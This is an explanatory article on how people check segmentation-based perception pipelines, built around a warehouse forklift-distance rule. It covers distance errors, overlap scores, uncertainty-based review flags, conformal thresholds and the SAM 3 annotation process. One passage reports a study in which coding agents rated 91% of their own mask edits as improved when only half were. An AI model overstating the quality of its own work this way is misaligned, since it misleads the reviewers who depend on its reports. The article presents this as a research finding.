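# Human checking of perception pipelines: reviewing segmentation, refining safety rules and resolving ambiguity

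## What is a perception pipeline, and where can a person step in?

A perception pipeline is a chain of software that turns an image into a judgement about the scene it shows. Car makers, hospitals and warehouse operators use such pipelines. A model first divides the image into labelled regions, other code computes facts from those regions, and a final step tests the facts against rules that people wrote. Each step can go wrong, and an early mistake carries through to the end, so people check and correct the pipeline's output at several points.

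Most of what follows uses the example of a fixed camera above a warehouse floor where people walk and forklifts drive. The site's rule is that no person may be within 3 m of a moving forklift. That distance appears in *Workers fatally injured by forklifts*, a safety alert that WorkSafe Victoria, the Australian state's workplace regulator, issued after two deaths.

### From image to verdict

The chain has five steps: image, mask, scene fact, rule and verdict. The image is one frame from the camera. A segmentation model then assigns its pixels to objects or classes, and the set of pixels for one object or class is a segmentation mask. In the warehouse, each person and each forklift gets a mask.

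A scene fact is a statement computed from masks, such as "a person is 2.9 m from the forklift". Computing a distance in metres requires the point where each object touches the floor and a map from positions in the image to positions on the floor. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022), a thesis, used the midpoint of the lower edge of the box around each pedestrian as the contact point, and took the scale from a manhole of known size in the camera's view. The precision of the distances therefore depended on that calibration and on how well the boxes fitted. In a pipeline that works with masks, the lowest pixels of the feet can replace the box's lower edge.

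The map itself is usually a homography, a formula that carries points on one plane to points on another. Szulc and Iwanowski (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*, reduce it to a simple relation for distance from the camera:

Y ≈ K / (v − v_h)

Here Y is the distance, v is the image row of the contact point, v_h is the row of the horizon, and K is a constant that depends on the camera and its mounting. Rows near the horizon cover much more floor than rows near the bottom of the image. If the contact point is wrong by one row, the distance is wrong by roughly Y²/K. K is about 4,000 for a camera 4 m up with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so a one-row error changes the distance by about 2.5 cm at 10 m from the camera and 10 cm at 20 m.

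A safety rule is a condition on scene facts that separates compliant from non-compliant scenes. The verdict is the pipeline's final output for one rule and one scene: complied, violated or not applicable. *General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses these three verdicts for a dataset of 3,006 traffic, construction and warehouse images. It first judges whether the rule applies to the scene and, if it does, whether the scene meets it. For the forklift rule, the first judgement depends on whether a forklift is moving and the second on the distance. A parked forklift with someone leaning on it therefore gets "not applicable", the verdict for 9,070 of the dataset's 15,030 pairs of image and rule set.

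De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, in *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, built a complete pipeline of this kind for a mobile robot. Their software turns segmentation masks into short statements in the form subject, relation, object ("robot inside restricted zone"). It derives further statements from these (two things less than 0.5 m apart are "near" each other) and tests the result against 14 formal constraints. It reports each violation with the statements that caused it, so a person who doubts a verdict can trace it back to a region of the image.

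### Three ways the forklift verdict can fail

Suppose a worker stands 20 m from the camera, with a moving forklift 3.2 m directly behind them. The worker's shoes are as dark as the floor, so the model misses the bottom three rows of pixels. Because the mask ends too high, the pipeline places the worker 0.3 m too far from the camera. The computed gap to the forklift shrinks to 2.9 m, which changes the verdict from complied to violated. If the forklift had been 8 m away, the same mistake would have given 7.7 m and left the verdict unchanged. If the forklift were on the camera's side of the worker, the mistake would increase the computed gap, so a true 2.9 m would become 3.2 m and a real violation would pass as compliance. The value of checking a mask therefore depends on how close the scene is to the limit, as well as on how bad the mask is.

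The next fault is in the rule's wording, which doesn't specify who counts as a person. An ordinary forklift has a driver on board, who is always within 3 m of it, so read literally, the rule makes every moving forklift a violation. Better masks won't fix this. The logistics company Cainiao addresses the problem in its own rules, which *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces as part of a benchmark built mainly on data from the company's warehouse cameras. These rules require "non-operators" to stay out of the warning zone if the forklift projects boundary lights, and otherwise to keep 2 m from its front and rear and 1 m from its sides. To apply them, the pipeline must also identify who is operating the forklift, so Zhou and colleagues' annotation scheme has separate identity labels for drivers, passengers and pedestrians.

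The short form of the rule omits another condition in WorkSafe Victoria's alert. The regulator recommends a minimum distance of 3 m from a forklift travelling at walking pace with its load at axle height. For a raised load, it recommends adding the height of the load and mast, so the distance for a mast and load 4 m high is 7 m. Someone standing 5 m from that forklift complies with the warehouse's rule but is 2 m closer than the regulator recommends.

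In the third case, the image is too dark to tell whether the forklift is moving. The masks may be as good as possible and the rule clear, but the image lacks the information. Even in good light, a single still does not show motion, which Ng and colleagues name as a key limitation of their dataset. A pipeline can compare successive frames, but in the dark a mask may shift between frames by as much as a slow forklift would travel.

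Conventions differ on what to record when an image does not show a fact clearly. In the LogiScope-VQA scheme, a forklift's status can be stationary, turning, moving straight, other or "unrecognizable". *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026), which uses explicit rules to derive compliance from annotated workplace images, applies the same caution to protective equipment. It marks a helmet as missing only if the head is visible and the helmet is confidently absent, and otherwise records "unknown", so that an obstructed view does not produce a false violation. Ng and colleagues have no such value. Under their guidelines, a worker whose head is out of view generally gets "not applicable" for the protective equipment rule. That keeps the verdicts to three, but it mixes scenes where the rule is irrelevant with scenes nobody could judge. The difference matters to a safety officer reading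 the log, because a forklift that cannot be seen might need attention, while a parked one does not. It seems better to treat "unknown" as a possible value of a scene fact, and to hold back the verdict until a person or a fixed default (say, "treat as moving") has supplied the missing value.

### Scoring a mask: IoU and Dice

Developers usually judge masks by an overlap score, a number from 0 to 1 for how well two masks coincide. Write A for the model's mask and B for a reference mask that an expert has drawn. The two common scores are

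IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars count pixels. IoU, short for intersection over union, is the share of all pixels in either mask that lie in both. Dice divides the shared pixels by the average size of the two masks. Neither score carries information that the other lacks: as Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, set out, each converts into the other, with Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). Dice is the higher of the two except at 0 and 1, where they agree, so it is worth checking which one a study reports.

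Suppose the reference mask for the worker with the missing shoes has 1,000 pixels, and the model finds 970 of them and adds no others. The intersection is 970 and the union is 1,000, so IoU is 0.97. Dice is 1,940 / 1,970, or about 0.985. This is an excellent mask by the usual standards, but it led to the wrong verdict. If the model had instead missed 30 pixels at the top of the worker's head, both scores would be the same and the distance would be right.

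This limitation is inherent in IoU. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes that the measure does not account for shapes, boundaries or distances, and that it penalises missed pixels more in small objects. If a distant worker's mask has only 200 pixels, missing 30 of them would lower IoU to 0.85. An overlap score is a reasonable summary of a model's masks in general, but the error in the position of the feet would be more useful for the forklift rule.

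Overlap can also mislead within the pipeline. De Gasperis and colleagues flag a robot as being in a restricted zone when the IoU between the robot's mask and the zone's exceeds a threshold. But a 1,000-pixel robot wholly inside a 20,000-pixel zone has an IoU of only 0.05. It would be safer to test what share of the robot's pixels falls inside the zone.

### Four tasks for a person, at three different times

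People do four kinds of work on a perception pipeline. Verification means accepting or rejecting an output without changing it. Correction means editing an output that was found to be wrong. Adjudication is a procedure for settling disagreements between experts. Rule writing sets the conditions and whom they cover. These tasks call for different skills. Almost anyone can see that a segmentation mask is missing a person's feet, but the decision to exempt a driver from a safety rule belongs to someone responsible for safety on the site.

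People can also do this work while building the model's training data, while testing the pipeline before release, or while the pipeline is running. In the warehouse, it might look like this.

| Task | Building the data | Testing before release | Live operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Accept or reject a worker's mask before it enters the training set | Confirm or reject verdicts on recorded scenes | Confirm or dismiss an alarm |
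| Correction | Redraw the missing shoes | Repair a faulty reference mask | Enter "stationary" for a forklift in the dark |
| Adjudication | Settle whether a blurred forklift was moving | Settle the reference verdict for a borderline scene | Mostly after the event, when two supervisors read an incident differently |
| Rule writing | Define "person" for the annotators | Exempt the driver after a run of false alarms | Revise the distance when loads or routes change |

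Projects often combine two of these tasks on one screen, but it helps to record them separately. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), a project on showing robots which part of an object to handle, reviewers accept, correct or reject machine-made masks. They can also note whether the model picked the wrong object, included too much or too little, or left a ragged edge. An annotator may redraw a rejected mask, but the original still counts as rejected, so the log accurately records what the model produced, which a folder of repaired masks would not.

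LogiScope-VQA shows how the tasks can follow one another while a team builds its data. Annotators drew boxes around objects and labelled them, and outside auditors sent substandard work back for correction. For the benchmark's questions, two specialists each answered half. A senior expert then answered all of them independently and, wherever the answers differed, either upheld the first answer or replaced it. A third round focused on the questions that had caused disagreement. The senior expert therefore judged disputes in which they had taken a side, which is cheap and quick but makes the result depend on one person's view.

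Rule writing is the easiest of the four to overlook because it is often called something else. Ng and colleagues took their rules from legislation and official standards and kept the wording where they could, but removed clauses with "except" or "unless", such as an exemption for the driver, so that people and models could apply each rule without ambiguity. Their guidelines for annotators, which shape the verdicts as much as the official wording does, then settled some of what the legal text leaves open. Under these guidelines, any accident with a forklift counts as a violation, even if the forklift is vacant.

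In live operation, the person has less time and usually sees the machine's output before forming their own judgment. This makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or stay close to it, even when it is wrong.

### Random and systematic error

Whether to repair outputs one at a time depends on whether the error recurs. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its average over many repetitions is generally taken to be zero. Systematic error is the remaining component, which repetition does not remove.

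The missing shoes are close to a random error. In the next frame the worker has moved and the light falls differently, so the model may find the shoes or mark an area that extends past them. Averaging over several frames reduces the error, but less so if the worker stands still and the same shadow covers the shoes each time.

Suppose instead that every mask is perfect, but the technician who installed the camera set the horizon three rows too low in the image. By Szulc and Iwanowski's formula, the distance error is about (ε/K)·Y², where ε is the error in the horizon's row, so it grows with the square of the distance Y from the camera. Part of this error cancels when the pipeline subtracts one position from another, because the worker and the forklift both shift in the same direction. But with K = 4,000, a worker 40 m from the camera and a forklift 2.9 m behind them still come out about 3.1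 m apart. The verdict is "complied" in every frame for as long as the camera stays there. Inspecting the masks one by one won't reveal the error, because the masks are correct.

This error also needs a different remedy, because editing masks would not correct it. Szulc and Iwanowski measure three known positions on the ground, fit a curve to the errors there, and apply the correction to everything the camera records afterwards. In simulations with more than 19 million test cases, this reduced the distance error on new paths in 93% of cases, with a median improvement of 90%. The mean improvement was lower, at 73.9%, because a minority of fits went badly. The simulations assumed an ideal camera and perfectly flat ground, so the improvement in a real warehouse is likely to be smaller.

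The distinction also matters for training data, because a model can learn a consistent mistake. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, added artificial errors to outlines of brain tumours and found that segmentation models were robust or fairly robust to unbiased errors but sensitive to biased ones. Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, ran a similar test on 500 heart ultrasound images. Their random errors could affect any structure, while their systematic errors always affected the same structure or always shrank the outlines. The random errors had little effect on the trained model, and the systematic errors harmed it more.

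The size of the errors may account for some of the damage in that comparison, because two of the three systematic error types also left the labels further from the truth than their random counterparts did. The third type, in which annotators merge the heart muscle with the chamber it surrounds, gives clearer evidence. Its systematic version left the labels closer to the truth than the random version did, but performance still deteriorated markedly.

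In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) controlled for the size of label errors in satellite and aerial images. They tuned four kinds of error until each lowered the labels' average IoU by the same amount. On all nine datasets, randomly shifted labels reduced the trained models' performance less than coarse labels, loose outlines or missing objects did. An earlier study that did not equalise the errors had ranked shifts as the most harmful. This ranking may not hold for forklifts, where a small shift at the feet is the error that matters, but the general pattern now has support from three different kinds of image.

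This pattern applies to training, though. A model trains on thousands of labels, so the random errors among them largely cancel. But a live alarm may depend on a single frame, where three missing rows of pixels on a shoe are enough to make the result wrong.

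## How does a system choose which masks a person should check?

A camera that records ten frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day, so nobody can inspect every mask. The pipeline can instead attach a review flag, an automatic mark that sends an output, or part of it, to a person. To place flags well, it must estimate the quality of each mask without the reference mask that IoU and Dice require. Most of the research comes from medical imaging, where expert reference masks exist for testing these estimates. The methods should carry over to warehouse and street images more readily than the error rates.

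### Estimating quality without a reference mask

The cheapest estimate comes from the segmentation model itself. For each pixel, the model outputs a probability for every class, and the pixel goes to the most probable one. That highest probability is the pixel's confidence. Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

H = −(1 / log C) · Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c and C is the number of classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when the classes share it equally. With two classes, a pixel given a 50% probability of being worker and 50% of being floor has an entropy of 1. At 90% to 10% the entropy is 0.47, and at 99% to 1% it is 0.08. The weakness of this measure is that the entropy comes from the same model as the mask. If the model gives a dark shoe a 1% chance of belonging to a person, the shoe is missing from the mask and the entropy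 at its pixels is low.

A system can choose masks for a person to check by looking for disagreement within an ensemble of models. Developers train the same kind of model a few times, with different random starting points or different parts of the data, and compare the masks. For a single pixel, they can calculate the share of models that disagree with the majority. For a whole mask, they can compute the Dice score between every two models' masks and average the results, which gives the pairwise Dice. Developers can also get several masks from one model, for example by switching off random parts of the network on each run (Monte Carlo dropout) or running it on flipped and otherwise altered copies of the image (test-time augmentation).

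As with the missing shoes, disagreement between models matters for the forklift rule only if it could change the verdict. A system could sensibly compute the distance using each model's mask and ask a person to check the masks when some distances fall below 3 m and others above it. This remains a suggestion, because the studies below cover only the masks.

*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) introduced a different method, which trains a new segmenter on just one image and the mask to be judged, as if that mask were correct. It then runs the segmenter on reference images for which experts have already drawn masks. The segmenter should do well on at least some of these images if the new mask is good and fail on all of them if it is bad. The method uses the best Dice score on the reference images as its estimate for the new mask.

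Training or fitting a segmenter for every mask is slow. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) instead uses models that take a few labelled examples as input and need no further training, and it selects the reference images most similar to the new one. It also reports a range for the mask's quality instead of a single number, and tests the approach on ten medical tasks. Earlier work had applied the method only to organs, because lesions vary too much in shape for one example to help much with the next. Workers are probably more like lesions than organs in this respect, because they crouch, carry boxes and block each other from view.

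The remaining approach learns from known mistakes. A quality regression network takes an image and a mask and predicts the mask's Dice score. An error map gives more detail by predicting how likely the mask is to be wrong at each pixel. *MARC* (2026), a paper on cell images, describes SegQC, which learns to predict error maps from masks that experts have corrected. Corrections that people make anyway can therefore be used to train the system to flag later masks. The approach also suits closed products, because it needs only the images and masks, whereas uncertainty methods need access to the model.

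### From pixel scores to one score per image

A review queue needs one score per image, and the default is to average the entropy of all its pixels. In a frame of a million pixels, 30 pixels of a worker's shoe with an entropy of 1 raise the average by 0.00003. A forklift close to the camera might have 4,000 boundary pixels with an entropy of 0.5, because the exact edge is always a little unclear. Those pixels raise the average by 0.002, more than sixty times as much, even if the forklift's mask is excellent. Reviewers therefore tend to get images with large objects.

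*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this step matters by comparing methods that earlier work had mostly studied separately. The comparison used 3D scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with Covid, plus a simplified 2D version of the brain tumour task. Most of the test sets included conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as other hospitals, scanners from other manufacturers or more low-grade tumours. The kidney tumour set had no such differences from its training data, but it contained enough hard cases to produce failures.

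Their measure ranks all masks by confidence. For any threshold, coverage is the share of masks that the system accepts without review, and selective risk is the average error (1 − Dice) among those masks. The area under the curve of risk against coverage, called AURC, is roughly the average risk over all thresholds, so a lower value is better.

Zenk and colleagues use four masks with errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72 to explain why ordinary rank correlation is a poor substitute for average selective risk. Selective risk is the mean error of the masks the system accepts. If the ranking is perfect, it is 0.10 for the best mask alone, 0.30 for the best two, 0.43 for the best three and 0.505 for all four, an average of 0.335. Swapping the last two masks raises the average only to 0.336, but swapping the first two raises it to 0.435 because the system would then accept a bad mask first. Rank correlation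 falls by the same amount for either swap.

Plain averaging was usually among the worst options. Leaving out a band around each object's boundary, or using only the least confident patch of the image, gave small improvements that varied by dataset. Models trained to combine several features did better on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate scans, which had only 26 training cases. Pairwise Dice between ensemble members was the most reliable method. On the kidney and Covid data, its AURC could be more than 0.1 below that of a single network with average entropy. Part of that gap arises because the ensemble's masks were better on average, and AURC reflects the quality of both the masks and the ranking.

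The benchmark also included a detector for unusual images. It came first on most datasets at recognising scans unlike the training data, but it wasn't among the best at finding bad masks. A model may still segment an unusual image well, such as one of a forklift in a new colour.

Later comparisons also support the case against averaging, but they complicate the choice of a replacement. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to summarise a map of pixel uncertainty on ten datasets, including street scenes, crops, microorganisms and tissue. The plain average ranked last overall at finding failures. The top method averaged only the most uncertain pixels, taking as many as the predicted objects occupy, so that a large empty background could not dilute the score. But the ranking varied by dataset, and the average did reasonably well on the street scenes. The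 paper recommends combining several summaries when nobody knows in advance what failures will look like.

*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) provides newer evidence for ensembles, measured on individual organs and bones. It counted a structure as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7 and measured how often a random failure received a higher uncertainty score than a random success (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). Disagreement among five models had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. Entropy ranged from 0.60 to 0.83, and for one of the two networks it did worse than assuming that small structures are risky. Reviewing the most uncertain 20% of structures would have caught 75% of one network's failures and 81% of the other's.

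An average of pairwise Dice scores can hide a problem in one structure among many. *OpenBrain* (2026), a release of machine-made brain labels, uses the 25th percentile of those scores instead, so that the weaker agreements determine the result. It also checks volume, because masks in roughly the same place can differ in size.

### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Even a good ranking needs a cutoff for what to send to the reviewer. Conformal risk control uses held-out cases to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, present the method for any system with a parameter λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases. Here, raising λ sends more pixels to the reviewer.

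The site first collects n calibration images with reference masks. It chooses a loss, for example the share of wrong pixels that receive no warning, and computes it for each image at every setting of λ. The loss must never rise as λ rises, must never exceed a known maximum B, and must be within the limit at the most cautious setting. R̂(λ) is the average loss over the n images, and α is the highest expected loss that the site will accept. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

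n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

If the site also knew the loss of the next image, it could average the loss over all n + 1 images and find the smallest λ, called λ*, that keeps this average at or below α. The value of λ* depends on which n + 1 images there are, but not on their order. If each of them is equally likely to be the new one, the new image's expected loss at λ* equals the average over all of them, so it is at most α.

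In practice, the new image's loss is unknown, so the rule uses its worst possible value, B. This never lowers the left-hand side, so the λ that satisfies the rule is at least as high as λ*. A higher, more cautious λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss stays at or below α.

With 100 calibration images, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 0.10, the condition becomes

(100/101) · R̂(λ) + 1/101 ≤ 0.10

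so R̂(λ) ≤ (0.10 × 101 − 1) / 100 = 0.091

The site has to keep its measured loss to 9.1% rather than 10% because it has only 100 images. With 1,000 images, the measured loss can be as high as 9.91%. With nine, it must be zero, and with fewer than nine, no threshold qualifies, so the system has to warn about everything.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing, with a limit of 10% on missed polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate was 9.87%, within the limit as the theory requires. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, and many individual splits exceeded the limit.

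The step from λ* to the new image requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the n + 1 images is equally probable. Independent random draws from the same source satisfy this condition. It fails if the threshold is set on a hundred frames from one quiet morning and then used through the night shift. Neighbouring frames are also nearly copies of one scene, so a hundred of them carry much less information than a hundred independent images.

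The guarantee doesn't apply to individual images either. An expected loss of 10% could mean that the system misses a tenth of the errors in every image, or that it misses all of them in one image out of ten and none in the rest.

Some losses, such as one minus Dice, don't work directly when λ controls how large a mask the model draws. One minus Dice falls as the mask grows towards the true outline, then rises once the mask spills over it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses of this kind the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

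### RACE-Triage: one limit for the outline, another for the rest

*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) shows that a valid guarantee can still protect the wrong pixels. It does so with RACE-Triage, a method that leaves the mask unchanged and marks the pixels a reviewer should inspect.

The network that produces the error map has to learn from realistic mistakes, and a segmenter makes few of them on images it trained on. Paul and colleagues therefore divided the training images into five parts, trained a segmenter on four and ran it on the fifth. They repeated this until every image had an out-of-fold prediction, meaning one from a segmenter that hadn't trained on it. They compared these predictions with the reference masks and trained a single separate network on all the errors. For each pixel, this network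 takes in the image, the segmenter's probability, the mask and the distance to the mask's outline. It doesn't use the segmenter's internal signals, because these differ between separately trained models and the final segmenter is trained anew on all five parts.

The team tested the method on ISIC 2018, a set of 2,594 close-up photographs of skin lesions, and BUSI, a set of 780 breast ultrasound images. They used an eighth of each set for calibration and another eighth for testing. They set the limit so that, on average, at most 20% of the wrong pixels in an image should go without a warning.

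A single threshold for the whole image (pooled control) met this target, missing 18.1% of errors on ISIC and 17.9% on BUSI. But it missed 31.8% and 36.4% of the errors more than five pixels from the mask's outline, in images of 256 by 256 pixels. This happens because the target counts all errors together, wherever they are. Suppose an image has 100 wrong pixels along the outline and 20 elsewhere. A threshold that catches 95 of those along the outline but only 5 of the others misses 20 out of 120, or 17%, so it meets the target despite missing three quarters of the errors away from the outline.

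The errors that matter are often places where the model has left out part of a lesion or marked one that isn't there. A reviewer who follows the outline will notice that it is slightly off, but may never look at those places. In the warehouse, that place would be the far aisle, where the second worker is.

Regional control applies the same rule separately to a band along the outline and to everything else, each time using only the calibration images that have errors in that region. On ISIC, this raised the error-map threshold for a warning from 0.215 to 0.260 near the outline and lowered it to 0.120 elsewhere.

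| | ISIC, pooled | ISIC, regional | BUSI, pooled | BUSI, regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed near the outline | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Errors missed elsewhere | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Share of the image with a warning, mean | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| The same, 95th percentile | 19.6% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 38.5% |
| Larger missing parts of lesions that received a warning | 72.2% | 81.8% | 61.1% | 76.3% |

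The last row is somewhat generous because a missing part counts as found once warnings cover a tenth of it. Warning about more pixels does not fully explain the gain for distant errors. When Paul and colleagues gave the single ranking the same number of pixels in each image as regional control, it still missed 28.4% of the distant errors on ISIC and 26.2% on BUSI.

Almost all the extra warnings fell on pixels that were already correct, and they were spread unevenly across images. On at least one ultrasound image in ten, the reviewer would have to look at more than a third of the image. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers work faster or correct more errors with these warnings, so the warned area is only an indirect measure of their effort.

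The guarantee concerns an average over many calibration and test sets, so the 20.9% on BUSI doesn't contradict it. When Paul and colleagues redivided the images 500 times, the mean was 19.3%, though 43% of the divisions still exceeded 20%. Without the small-sample correction, the mean was 21.4%. The correction mattered because only 49 calibration images had errors away from the outline. However, BUSI doesn't record which images come from the same patient, so nobody can confirm that the images are independent.

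A site may want a guarantee about individual images instead of an average. Paul and colleagues tested a stricter rule that allows at most 5% of the images with errors in a region to exceed the 20% limit for that region. The rule flagged 23.7% of the average skin image and 38.6% of the average ultrasound image, which seems too much for routine review.

The ISIC thresholds did not work well on PH², a separate set of 200 skin images, where they missed 21.4% of errors near the outline and 26.2% elsewhere. These lesions were larger, and the segmenter tended to leave out their margins. Paul and colleagues then recalibrated the thresholds on 100 PH² images, without changing the networks, and tested them on the other 100, over 100 random splits. The average miss rates fell to 19.1% near the outline and 19.3% elsewhere, while the warned area grew from 13.9% to 16.2%. This suggests that a new camera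 in a warehouse needs a new set of labelled local frames. The number needed, which this result doesn't establish, depends on how many of the frames contain the kind of error that matters.

### Confident errors

The quality of the score limits how well any threshold can work. Paul and colleagues compared scores by using each one to select 10% of the image and measuring the share of distant errors in that area. Entropy found 21.4% of them on ISIC and 15.2% on BUSI. Test-time augmentation did slightly better, disagreement among five models reached 26.8% and 20.4%, and the learned error map reached 52.6% and 42.9%. These results don't contradict those of Zenk and colleagues, who ranked whole masks rather than locating wrong pixels within them. Ensemble disagreement seems a good way to choose which images to open, and an error map seems a better guide to where to look in them.

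Uncertainty is a poor guide to distant errors because it is concentrated along outlines, where the model gives two classes similar probabilities. If the model misses an object entirely, there is no predicted outline, and the model confidently labels every pixel of the object as background, so the entropy there is close to zero. Retraining the model does not necessarily help, since models trained on the same data can make the same errors. In one of Zenk and colleagues' kidney scans, all the ensemble members marked the same wrong region, so their agreement made a bad mask look reliable.

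Evaluations can also miss such cases. In *IMPACT-Seg*, a structure's uncertainty score is an average over its predicted region, so a structure with no predicted region has no score. The AUROC figures therefore exclude the 75 and 88 structures that the two networks missed entirely, around 2% of all their failures. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (2026) found a larger problem with tumours on PET scans, where one model missed 54.9% of lesions smaller than 15 mm, compared with 8.8% of those above 30 mm. Missed lesions typically added an error of only 0.3% to a patient's total tumour volume, so checking the total would be unlikely to reveal them.

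The same weakness is worse in the forklift pipeline. A distant worker who covers 200 pixels takes up 0.02% of a million-pixel frame. If the model misses that worker, the pipeline computes no distance and reports no violation, so the log looks the same as it would for an empty aisle.

Researchers have tested several remedies, with mixed results. One is to set a limit for whole objects as well as for pixels. When Paul and colleagues added a threshold calibrated on connected groups of wrong pixels, the share of larger missing parts that received a warning rose from 81.8% to 89.7% on ISIC, and the warned area grew by 1.5 percentage points. This works where the error map gives at least a weak sign of error. In one ultrasound image, the segmenter missed a small lesion completely and the error map barely responded, so the policy with the added threshold (regional control) warned about only part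 of the lesion, and the policy without it (pooled control) warned about none of it. In another case, both policies left the inside of a confident false detection unmarked. Paul and colleagues conclude that fixing these cases would require either a better error map or warnings over much of the image.

A system can also combine several summaries of the uncertainty map. The method of Guarino and colleagues learns which combinations of values are normal and flags images that depart from them, even if their total uncertainty is low. It reduced the number of undetected confident failures on a set of tissue images. But it needs a large, representative sample of normal images, and it can detect a failure only if the failure leaves some trace in the uncertainty map.

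IMPACT-Seg compared a 2.5D and a 3D network and found that disagreement between the two was a weaker signal than disagreement among five copies of either one (AUROC 0.84 to 0.92). This gives little support to the idea that models with different designs have different blind spots, though the test again covered only structures with a predicted region. Starting instead from every object that any of the models finds would be worthwhile, because a worker whom one model detects and four miss would then be sent to a person for checking, although an object that all the models miss would still go unchecked.

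Reverse classification accuracy can also fail to reveal that a mask omits a worker. If a mask outlines two workers well but omits a third, a segmenter trained on it may still do well on the reference images, which would give the mask a high score. A segmenter trained on an empty mask learns to find nobody and fails on the reference images, so the mask gets a low score whether it missed workers or the aisle was empty.

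The newest proposal is to have a general AI model inspect the masks. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote their own segmentation programs for 13 medical tasks and then inspected pictures of the masks one by one. This helped most with the worst tenth of the masks, raising their average Dice from 0.173 to 0.264. But the agents rated 91% of the cases they had edited as improved, when only 50% were. They rescued 30% of failed masks (those with a Dice below 0.5), compared with 85% when Cao and colleagues told them the true Dice score after each attempt.

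The agents also trained their own estimators of Dice, but in the median run these closed none of the gap to the true score. Cao and colleagues conclude that an agent can tell which cases are hard but not whether its own edit has improved a mask. Agents are therefore more promising for choosing masks to review than for approving repairs. It is still unclear how many confident misses they would notice, because a Dice score below 0.5 covers many kinds of failure.

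None of these methods can show how many errors it misses at a particular site. To estimate that number, people have to check a random sample of the unflagged images.

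## How are masks verified and corrected, and how long does it take?

Accepting a good mask takes a person seconds, while redrawing a bad one can take minutes. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) cites a large annotation study by Benenson and colleagues in which people took about four seconds to decide that a mask needed no clicks. Later rounds of correction took longer, which fits the idea that small errors are harder to find than large ones. Big projects therefore try to accept as many masks as possible on verification alone and correct only the rest.

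One well-documented project produced the training data for SAM 3, a segmentation model that Meta released in November 2025. SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object in an image. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe the production process, which they call a data engine, and report how long people spent on it.

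### From a phrase to finished masks

The unit of work is an image paired with a phrase. A captioning model describes the image, and a parser picks noun phrases out of the caption. Later versions of the engine also add phrases for things that are not in the image but that the current SAM 3 masks anyway, such as "tabby cat" for an image of a grey Siamese cat. Carion and colleagues found that SAM 3 was much worse at recognising when an object is absent if it was trained without these difficult phrases. Pairs whose phrase matches nothing in the image are called negatives, and they make up 88.5% of the main dataset.

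A model then proposes masks. At first, an existing detector drew boxes around objects, and SAM 2, Meta's previous model, turned the boxes into masks. Once a first version of SAM 3 existed, it took over this job.

In the next step, mask verification, an annotator sees the image, the phrase and the proposed masks, and accepts or rejects each mask. To pass, a mask must show what the phrase names and have no holes or missing parts.

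In exhaustivity verification, a different annotator checks that every instance of the phrase has an accepted mask. If nothing is missing, the pair is finished. "Nothing missing" is the correct answer for a negative with no accepted masks, so no drawing is needed. If something is missing, the annotator also records whether at least one of the missing objects can be separated from its neighbours or all of them are too crowded.

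Annotators manually correct only the pairs that fail this check. They click on the missing objects, and SAM 1, an older model, turns the clicks into masks. They can also edit or remove masks, or put a single group mask over objects too small or crowded to separate. At every step they can reject a phrase too vague to mask, such as "it" or "blue".

In the first phase, people verified all 4.3 million pairs. Meta then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, on their answers to create two AI verifiers, one for each question, that do the same accept-or-reject task. With their help, the second phase added 122 million pairs and the third added 19.5 million, many of them harder. Meta also retrained SAM 3 thirteen times during these two phases, so its proposals improved and fewer masks needed correction.

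### Why two questions come before any editing

Mask verification covers only the masks the model has drawn, so a warehouse frame with two well-outlined workers would pass even if the model had missed a third. The exhaustivity question is whether any masks are missing, an error that uncertainty scores rarely flag.

The order of the checks also matters. When an annotator rejects the mask of a real object, that object is left without a mask and counts as missing in the next check. The answer to the exhaustivity question is then enough to decide whether the pair needs correction.

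Asking the question outright also gives a clearer record than most correction tools do. In those tools, a person marks what is wrong, and it is tempting to treat everything else as approved. Sporring warns against this, because an unmarked region may be correct, but the person may also have overlooked it, found it ambiguous or left it for later. If people mark only real errors, then

share of regions marked = share that are wrong × share of wrong regions that people notice and mark

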